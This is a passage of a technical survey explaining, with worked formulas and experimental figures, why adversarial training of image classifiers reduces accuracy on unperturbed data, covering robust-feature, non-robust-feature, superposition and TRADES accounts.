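# Why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unperturbed data: the theoretical explanations

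## Standard error, robust error and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to withstand small changes that an opponent makes to its inputs. It usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the method among three kinds of defence that have held up against strong attacks, and also notes the loss of accuracy.

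This drop in accuracy is puzzling because the changes to the inputs are typically too small for a person to notice and leave the correct answer as it was, so the classifier still trains on correctly labeled examples. Since 2018 theorists have offered several explanations, most of them based on small artificial learning problems in which they can calculate or simulate the drop. Some attribute it to the data, others to the kinds of function that training can choose from, the limited number of examples, or the training objective itself.

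### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers demonstrated such inputs in 2004 for the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

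Much simpler models have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per pixel, trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits after the attack changed every pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). People can still read the altered digits easily.

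### Two kinds of error

Write x for an input, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, y for its correct label, and f for the classifier. The standard error of f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Standard accuracy is one minus this. For the robust error, an adversary may first replace x with any member of a perturbation set B(x), the collection of permitted alterations of x. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it as the probability that at least one of these alterations leads to a wrong answer:

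robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ]

In most work on images, B(x) contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. These changes are called ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, because the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. A common ε for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. In regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, the expected squared error replaces the probability of a mistake, and the robust version uses the largest squared error within B(x).

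The adversary may leave x unchanged, so a classifier's robust error is never smaller than its standard error, and the two are equal at ε = 0, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). A classifier with a robust error close to zero would therefore also have a standard error close to zero. The conflict arises among classifiers with larger robust errors, where the one with the lowest robust error can have a higher standard error than a much less robust one.

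Robust error is a sensible target only if the adversary cannot change the right answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) call a label-preserving perturbation "consistent", meaning that the correct output has the same distribution for the altered input as for the original. Their examples include small rotations, changes of brightness and, in text, replacing a word with a synonym.

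### The training objective

Standard training adjusts the parameters θ of a model (in a neural network, its connection weights) to reduce the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training examples. The loss is a smooth measure of how wrong the output is, and it stands in for the count of mistakes, which is hard to minimize directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example by the largest loss that the adversary can cause:

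minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and Δ is the set of perturbations the adversary may use. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that maximizes the current model's loss, and the outer minimization searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

For a neural network no formula gives the worst δ, so the inner problem calls for a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the limits, computes how the loss would respond to a change in each coordinate of the input, and shifts every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss:

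δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y))

The method then moves any coordinate of δ above ε or below −ε back to that limit. This is the projection in the method's name. The cycle then repeats. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. They then updated θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and started a new search each time the same images came up again.

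PGD can miss the worst perturbation. A robust accuracy measured in an experiment is therefore the accuracy against one particular attack, and a better search can only lower it. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 56.1% of the test images correctly under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. There is some evidence that PGD did not miss much worse perturbations nearby. For individual images, PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at very similar losses, without outliers.

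### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the search is unnecessary, because a short calculation gives the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly. Such a classifier has a weight wᵢ for each coordinate and predicts the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Its margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin to

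y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ)

The adversary's aim is to make the last term as low as possible. That term is a sum of separate contributions y wᵢ δᵢ, one per coordinate. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, no contribution can go below −ε|wᵢ|, and the choice δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ) reaches this minimum in every coordinate at once. Adding up gives

worst margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d| is the ℓ1 norm of w. The classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of x exactly when its ordinary margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁.

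Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to explain why inputs with many coordinates are so easy to attack. If the weights have average size m, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by εmd, which grows with d even though no single coordinate moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, shifting one value changes the margin by about 0.0003, while shifting all of them in the worst direction lowers it by about 0.96.

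The formula also turns adversarial training of a linear model into an ordinary minimization. In logistic regression, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−margin)), and adversarial training replaces the margin with its worst-case value. The term ε‖w‖₁ then resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in adversarial training the penalty is instead inside the loss and can fade once the margins are large. They add that adversarial training only worsens the fit when a model already has trouble fitting the data.

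### The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10

Early results suggested that adversarial training could reduce standard error. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples, its standard test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as shifted or mirrored images.

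On photographs the outcome was different. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, set out the problem with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
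| Robust accuracy, training images | not given | 100% |

These are historical figures. The test accuracies for adversarial training match those that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 for a wide residual network, a large image classifier, at ε = 8/255 against PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy has risen considerably since then, but robust models still have lower standard accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 models average 7.6 percentage points below normally trained models of the same or a related architecture.

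In the table, adversarial training raises the standard test error from 4.8% to 12.7%, although neither network makes any mistakes on the unaltered training images. Schmidt and colleagues report the same pattern for a wide residual network that fits the CIFAR-10 training set fully, even against the adversary, but has about 87% standard accuracy and 47% robust accuracy on test images. Adversarial training thus harms standard generalization, which is a trained model's performance on new unperturbed inputs. The drop from 100% to 45.8% is a failure of robust generalization, which is its performance on new perturbed inputs.

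### Four places where the loss could arise

The two goals may conflict even with unlimited data and a free choice of function. The Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label, has the lowest possible standard error. If an allowed perturbation can change the Bayes classifier's label, a different function may have the lowest robust error. Tsipras et al. and Zhang et al. constructed problems of this type. The CIFAR-10 training images show no sign of such a conflict, since a single function classifies all of them correctly, along with the perturbed versions that PGD found. But the goals can still conflict on new images, even when a network fits a finite training set perfectly.

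Raghunathan and colleagues reasoned in 2020 that if people cannot perceive the perturbations, human vision is a robust and accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues are wary of this inference because people score below the best models on some benchmarks. This may be because the models use non-robust features, which are properties of the input that predict the label but that an allowed perturbation can reverse. A model that has to give up these features may lose its accuracy advantage over people.

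Even where a robust and accurate function exists, it may lie outside the hypothesis class, the set of functions training can choose from. A linear classifier, for example, cannot represent a curved boundary, however many examples it is trained on. Raghunathan and colleagues take the 100% training accuracy as a sign that the class is rich enough in practice, and they point out in a later paper that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images. But both observations concern a finite set of images. Li, Jin and colleagues prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) that a network of moderate size can fit such a set robustly, while low robust error on new inputs may require a network exponentially large in the number of input coordinates.

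A third possibility is that the class does contain a good function, but the training sample is too small to single it out. Large networks commonly interpolate, meaning they fit the training data exactly, and many functions do this. The inductive bias of training, such as a preference for smooth functions or small weights, determines which of them it returns. Adversarial training excludes functions that fail on perturbed training images, and the preferred function among those that remain may do worse on new inputs than the one standard training would have returned. Adversarial training would then need more examples to reach a given standard error (a higher sample complexity), and the loss of accuracy would shrink as the data grew.

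On this account, one would expect perfect scores on the training images and unequal scores on the test images. Such scores are weak evidence for it, because a network that memorizes its training images could produce them even if the goals conflicted. The account also conflicts with an intuition that Raghunathan and colleagues state themselves, that the robust objective should help a learner generalize because it adds correct information about the true function.

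Lastly, optimization may fail to find good parameters even when they exist and the data would suffice. On CIFAR-10, the training accuracy of 100% is evidence against an outright failure. On MNIST, such a failure does seem to have occurred. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a loss of standard accuracy there, but Raghunathan and colleagues traced it to adversarial training that had not converged, and saw no loss when they used a different random initialization. Optimization may also play a subtler role even when training accuracy is perfect. When many networks fit the training data, the optimizer's path determines which one training produces, and the robust objective may steer that path towards networks that generalize badly.

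The inference from perfect training accuracy also does not extend to networks whose training is stopped early. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. Stopping early therefore gives the most robust network, but that network has not fitted the perturbed training images as closely as it could, so the 100% in the table does not show whether capacity or optimization limited it.

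## A data distribution whose most accurate features are the easiest to perturb

Accuracy and robustness can conflict because of the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a learning problem in which one feature predicts the label fairly well and cannot be reversed by the adversary. Thousands of other features are almost useless individually but together predict the label almost perfectly, and the adversary can reverse them with a very small perturbation. The most accurate classifier has to use these easily perturbed features, however much training data is available.

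### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 coordinates:

x₁ = y with probability p, and x₁ = −y with probability 1 − p

xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1), independently, for i = 2, …, d + 1

The second line means that each weak feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

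With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise but keeps the small mean. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign therefore matches the label for about 99.9% of inputs, compared with 95% for the sign of x₁.

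An adversary that can move every coordinate by up to ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This changes the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average has the correct sign for only about 0.1% of inputs. No single weak feature looks unusual, because the shift is 6% of the standard deviation of its noise. The same shift can't change the sign of x₁, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

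The Bayes classifier uses all the coordinates. It predicts the sign of the log-odds,

x₁ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

Here x₁ contributes 2.9 toward or against the label, while the weak features together contribute an average of 18 toward it. The classifier's standard accuracy is 99.95%, and its robust accuracy is below 1%. A learner with unlimited data that is trained, as usual, to minimize mistakes would approach this classifier.

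### Why no classifier escapes the conflict

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier on this distribution, including nonlinear ones and ones that use full knowledge of the probabilities. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the adversary has ε ≥ 2η, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This turns N(ηy, 1) into N(−ηy, 1), exactly the distribution that the weak features have in the other class. Any classifier then faces two kinds of input. Either x₁ and the weak features point to the same class, or they point to different classes. Define

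A = the probability that the classifier contradicts both when they agree

B = the probability that it contradicts the weak features when they disagree

On unperturbed inputs the weak features always come from the correct class. With probability p, x₁ is correct too, and the classifier errs with probability A. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier errs if it contradicts the weak features. So

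standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

After the attack the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is still correct, and the classifier is right only if it contradicts the weak features. With probability 1 − p, everything points to the wrong class, and it is right only if it contradicts both. So

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Since p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Replacing the coefficient of A by this larger number gives

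pB + (1 − p)A ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · [pA + (1 − p)B] ≤ δp/(1 − p)

A stronger adversary could do at least as much damage, so the bound also holds for robust accuracy in general.

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which the classifier based on x₁ alone attains. The factor is 19 because x₁ and the weak features disagree on 95% of attacked inputs but only 5% of ordinary ones. Following the weak features when they disagree with x₁ raises accuracy on ordinary inputs and lowers it on attacked ones.

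### What adversarial training learns here

Unlike the bound, Theorem 2.2 describes which classifier training will find. It applies to a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimizes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) plus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector w. Tsipras and colleagues minimize the expected loss over the whole distribution, which corresponds to unlimited data. They assume that the weak features are somewhat stronger, with η ≥ 4/√d (0.04 when d is 10,000), and that p ≤ 0.975, and they set the penalty so that w has length 1.

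Standard training then gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. The weak features are interchangeable, so they all receive the same weight and act like one combined feature z. At η = 4/√d, z has mean 4y and variance 1. If z's weight were below 1/√2, z would be too weak to compensate fully whenever x₁ was wrong, and the expected loss would exceed 0.016(1 − p), which is at least 0.0004 for p ≤ 0.975. A classifier with all its weight on z has a smaller loss. The optimal classifier therefore weights z at least as heavily as x₁, so z almost always determines the prediction, and the adversary can reverse z.

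Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst-case margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. A weak feature with positive weight wᵢ contributes wᵢ(yxᵢ − ε) to this margin, which is wᵢ(η − ε) on average. When ε exceeds η, this average is negative, so setting the weight to zero raises the average worst-case margin. It also removes some noise and reduces the penalty, so the optimum gives every weak feature zero weight. The classifier then uses only x₁, and its standard and robust accuracy both equal p for any ε below 1.

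Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same cut-off in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation, as the calculation predicts. They also used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. When they kept few enough pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

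### Which assumptions produce the loss

The trade-off arises only if the robust feature is imperfect. With p = 1, x₁ alone would be right for every input, attacked or not. With p = 0.999, giving up the weak features would lower accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The theory does not give a value of p for photographs. A p of about 0.87 would reproduce the standard accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, but this match would not be evidence for the explanation, because some p would fit almost any gap.

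The conflict in the constructed problem also depends on the input having no other robust features that could replace the weak ones. Suppose the input contained five robust features instead of one, each right 95% of the time and making its mistakes independently. A majority vote among them would be right 99.9% of the time, as often as the average of the 10,000 weak features, and the adversary could not change the vote.

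The third condition concerns the size of the perturbation. With the numbers used above, the accuracies of the two simplest classifiers are:

| Perturbation size ε | Average of the weak features | x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At ε = 0.01, the average has higher standard and robust accuracy than x₁, so almost no conflict remains. Its robust accuracy falls below that of x₁ at an ε of about 0.014. The theorem's condition ε ≥ 2η is sufficient for its bound because it lets the adversary reproduce the other class exactly, but a milder conflict begins at a much smaller ε.

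A less visible assumption is that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. The evidence in an attacked input favors the other class, because the weak features now contribute about 18 to the log-odds of the wrong label, while x₁ contributes only 2.9 to those of the right one. In Raghunathan and colleagues' terms, the perturbation is not consistent. The label stays the same by assumption, as it would if a person judged the input by x₁. Human vision gives reason to doubt that photographs are like this.

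Unlike explanations based on sample size, this one does not depend on a shortage of data. The bound applies to all classifiers, and the result on adversarial training assumes the whole distribution is available. The explanation is also consistent with one pattern in the image experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on large training sets but could raise it on small ones.

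Real networks also trade robust accuracy for standard accuracy, but at a different rate. Tsipras and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one on perturbed images only and the other on batches that were half unperturbed. The mixed batches raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Robust accuracy therefore fell by less than one point for each point gained in standard accuracy, whereas it can fall by 19 points in the constructed problem with p = 0.95.

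### Do image networks use fragile features?

The constructed problem contains fragile features by design. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) set out to show that image datasets also contain them and that networks use them. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its correlation with the label, E[y · f(x)], is positive, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst perturbation of every input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is non-robust. In the distribution above, x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, which the attack doesn't change, while each weak feature has a correlation of about 0.03, which the attack turns into about −0.03.

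Their first experiment removed non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in its penultimate layer, which the network uses to compute its answer. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They then gave the new image x's label. The features that the robust network used therefore still matched the label, while the rest of the image came from a randomly chosen picture and had no systematic connection to the label.

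Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the construction with the activations of a normally trained network. The perturbations here are limited by their ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, instead of by the largest change.

| Training images and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
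|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's features, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the normal network's features, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the "robustified" images produced substantial robustness, although the new network never saw an adversarial example. Stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by no more than two points, and the results were the same for other network architectures. A network's fragility therefore comes at least partly from its training data.

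The experiment is less informative about the loss of standard accuracy. The network trained on robustified images scored 9.9 points below the normal one, but the control network scored 7.6 points below it, even though its training images kept a normal network's features. Rebuilding the images may therefore account for most of the drop, leaving only 2.3 points that could reflect the missing non-robust features.

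A second experiment did the opposite and left only non-robust features connected to the labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, applied a small perturbation (ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10) that made a normally trained network assign the image to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation now simply has the wrong label. They trained a fresh network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels:

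| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations were only quirks of the network that produced them, we would expect a new network to learn nothing useful from them.

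The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. With random targets, the perturbation might also nudge some robust features towards the new label. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, every class receives the label of the next one, so robust features are consistently paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would fail on ordinary test images. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore due to non-robust features, despite the misleading robust features in the training data.

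Ilyas and colleagues also used such features to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. They trained five architectures on the set with fixed targets, which they had built using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. Adversarial examples also carry over between classifiers trained independently on the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because those classifiers all use the same weak features.

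Some adversarial examples do not fit this description. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network, do not transfer to others, and are useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of weights. Removing these bugs need not lower accuracy, since they carry no information about the label.

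### Fragile features without a loss of accuracy

The relabelling experiment shows that networks can use non-robust features and that these features predict the label, but this does not imply that a robust network must be less accurate. Giving up non-robust features would lower accuracy only if they also contained information that the robust features lack. In the constructed distribution, they do because p < 1.

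Ilyas and colleagues analyse one case where this happens. Two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of x·(Σ⁻¹μ). It puts a large weight on directions with little variation, where even a small difference between the classes is informative, and these are also the directions in which a small perturbation does the most harm. Robust training, in a slightly simplified form of the problem, learns the correct means but replaces Σ by

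Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as ε grows. The formula makes every direction look noisier than it is, and the quietest directions change most in proportion. Suppose two coordinates separate the classes, with variances 1 and 0.01 and means 1 and 0.2, and let λ be 10. Robust training then treats the variances as 1.19 and 0.137. The weight on the quiet coordinate, relative to the other, falls to less than a tenth of its ideal value, and standard accuracy drops from 98.7% to 90.8%.

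They then describe a very similar data distribution in which adversarial training does not lower accuracy. Many classifiers are perfectly accurate on this distribution. Standard training finds one whose predictions change easily under small perturbations, while adversarial training finds one that is also perfectly robust. Both distributions involve the same kind of non-robust features, so evidence that networks use such features does not show which case applies.

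Li and Li (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* by analyzing how neural networks learn features. They model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a robust pattern of the image's class, and many more contain a non-robust one. A network trained in the standard way learns mainly the non-robust patterns, so an adversary can fool it by replacing them with those of another class. The non-robust patches resemble the weak coordinates of Tsipras and colleagues. But the robust patches in Li and Li's model carry the correct class's pattern with some noise added, whereas x₁ is wrong for 5% of inputs. The model therefore explains fragility under standard training without requiring a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

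### Fragile details of robust patterns

Robust and non-robust features are separate coordinates in the constructed distribution, but they may overlap in a photograph. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small details of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to statistical artefacts with no connection to the visible object.

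To decide between these, they combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on relabelled, perturbed images, so that only non-robust features were useful for learning. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features were useful for classification. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance.

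On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on images rebuilt from robust networks, against 10% for guessing. With fixed targets, which rule out leakage, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. Results with fixed targets were clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, at 21.8% to 24.4% against about 11% for guessing. The overlap is therefore real but, at least on CIFAR-10, quite small once leakage is excluded. Training also worked less well than in the original experiments. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, these networks reached 46.8% with random targets and 21.9% with fixed ones, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% originally.

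On this view, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by preventing a network from using real details of the object. It is unclear how much accuracy should fall, because a robust network might recover the same information from the larger pattern around those details.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, are more sceptical about the value of non-robust features. They found these features useful for supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, but poor for three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. They call the features shortcuts specific to a way of learning. This would suggest that the accuracy non-robust features provide depends on the training method and not only on the data. They also found that networks trained without labels on data filtered to keep robust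 features were still largely non-robust, so filtering the data is not always enough to make a network robust.

### Superposition

A different family of explanations places the fragility in how a network stores features, and less in the features themselves. A layer with n neurons can represent only n features along perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from any given input, however, the layer can store many more than n along directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It has a cost: reading off the value of feature j gives

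aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few of them are active and the interference is small. An adversary can activate many at once, each only slightly, so that their contributions add up, much as thousands of small pixel changes do in a linear classifier.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When they made the features sparser, the network stored more of them per unit and became more vulnerable. When they trained it on adversarial examples, it stored fewer, and the overlap between features was on average half as large as in comparable non-robust networks. In ResNet-18, an image network, they measured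 superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

From this they predict that a robust network should be less accurate on unperturbed data. Superposition lets a small network act like a much larger one, so if robustness requires less superposition, a robust network has less effective capacity. They say the trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable" if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples. They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently, suggesting that a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. But they could not change superposition directly in an image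 network, so they could not measure how much of the network's fragility or loss of accuracy superposition causes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment uses the same type of small network, with 30 strong features designed to be robust and 70 faint ones designed to be non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every sparsity level tested, including two at which standard training kept all 100, and a network that represents fewer features needs less superposition.

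The experiment's design makes this outcome likely. The faint features never exceed 0.2, but the adversary's budget is roughly 0.9 or more. That budget is a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features account for most of that length. The network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them, so the experiment can't show a drop in standard accuracy.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. Because a formula determines the correct label, they could check that each attack left it unchanged. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those they calculated from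 the overlaps between class directions. When the layer had as many units as classes, the network stored the classes along perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

In this task, then, a wide enough layer removes the fragility without lowering accuracy. Widening the final layer did not lower accuracy in their image networks either. On CIFAR-10, vision transformers with a final layer of two units had a standard accuracy of 58.7% and strongly overlapping class directions, while those with ten units had an accuracy of 89.3% and little overlap. The extra units gave the network room to reduce interference and increase accuracy together, whereas Gorton and Lewis consider a network of fixed size, which must store less to reduce interference.

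Attacks on the ten-unit networks still succeeded, but the correlation between their structure and the overlaps fell from 0.89 to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave the effect of adversarial training on these overlaps to future work.

Other measurements contradict the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Adversarial training increased this number up to twofold in two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on width, as single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with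 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers, but this rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues infer that a network may need enough spare capacity for additional, defensive features to become robust without losing capability. If so, widening a network should reduce the loss of standard accuracy. Widening would not help on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because their bound holds for networks of any width.

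## Alternating labels on a line, and how far apart image classes lie

Zhang and colleagues constructed another learning problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict whatever network is used. The input has a single coordinate, and there is no noise. The conflict arises because the correct label changes within the distance the adversary can move an input.

### Labels that switch every ε

The input x is uniformly distributed on the interval from 0 to 1. The label is −1 on the first stretch of length ε, +1 on the second, −1 on the third, and so on. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stretches, five for each label.

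The Bayes classifier labels every stretch correctly, so it makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs. But every x lies within ε of a stretch with the other label, so the adversary can always move x there, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs, whether or not the adversary moves them.

| | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
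| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. A classifier between the two extremes can match the true labels on a fraction a of the line and predict +1 on the rest. Its standard error is (1 − a)/2 and its robust error is about (1 + a)/2. These add up to about 1, so each point gained in standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by about one point.

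The conflict disappears if the perturbation is small compared with the stretches. Suppose the stretches are 0.1 long, but the adversary can move x by only 0.01. The Bayes classifier then fails under attack only within 0.01 of one of the nine switches, which is 18% of the line, and no other classifier does better. The conflict begins when the perturbation exceeds 0.025, a quarter of a stretch. Beyond that size, giving some stretches the label of their neighbours lowers the robust error. Each relabelled stretch adds 0.1 to the error but removes two switches, each of which contributes twice the perturbation size.

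### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

The middle column of the table comes from an identity that holds for every classifier and every distribution:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier gets x right but an allowed perturbation changes its answer. The identity holds because an adversary succeeds only if the classifier was already wrong about x or if it was right and the perturbation changed its answer, and these two cases can't both occur.

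Zhang and colleagues derived a training method from this, called TRADES. The method replaces each of the two counts of mistakes with a smooth loss φ, such as the logistic loss. If f(x) is a score whose sign is the predicted label, TRADES minimizes the average of

φ( y f(x) ) + max over x′ in B(x) of φ( f(x) f(x′)/λ )

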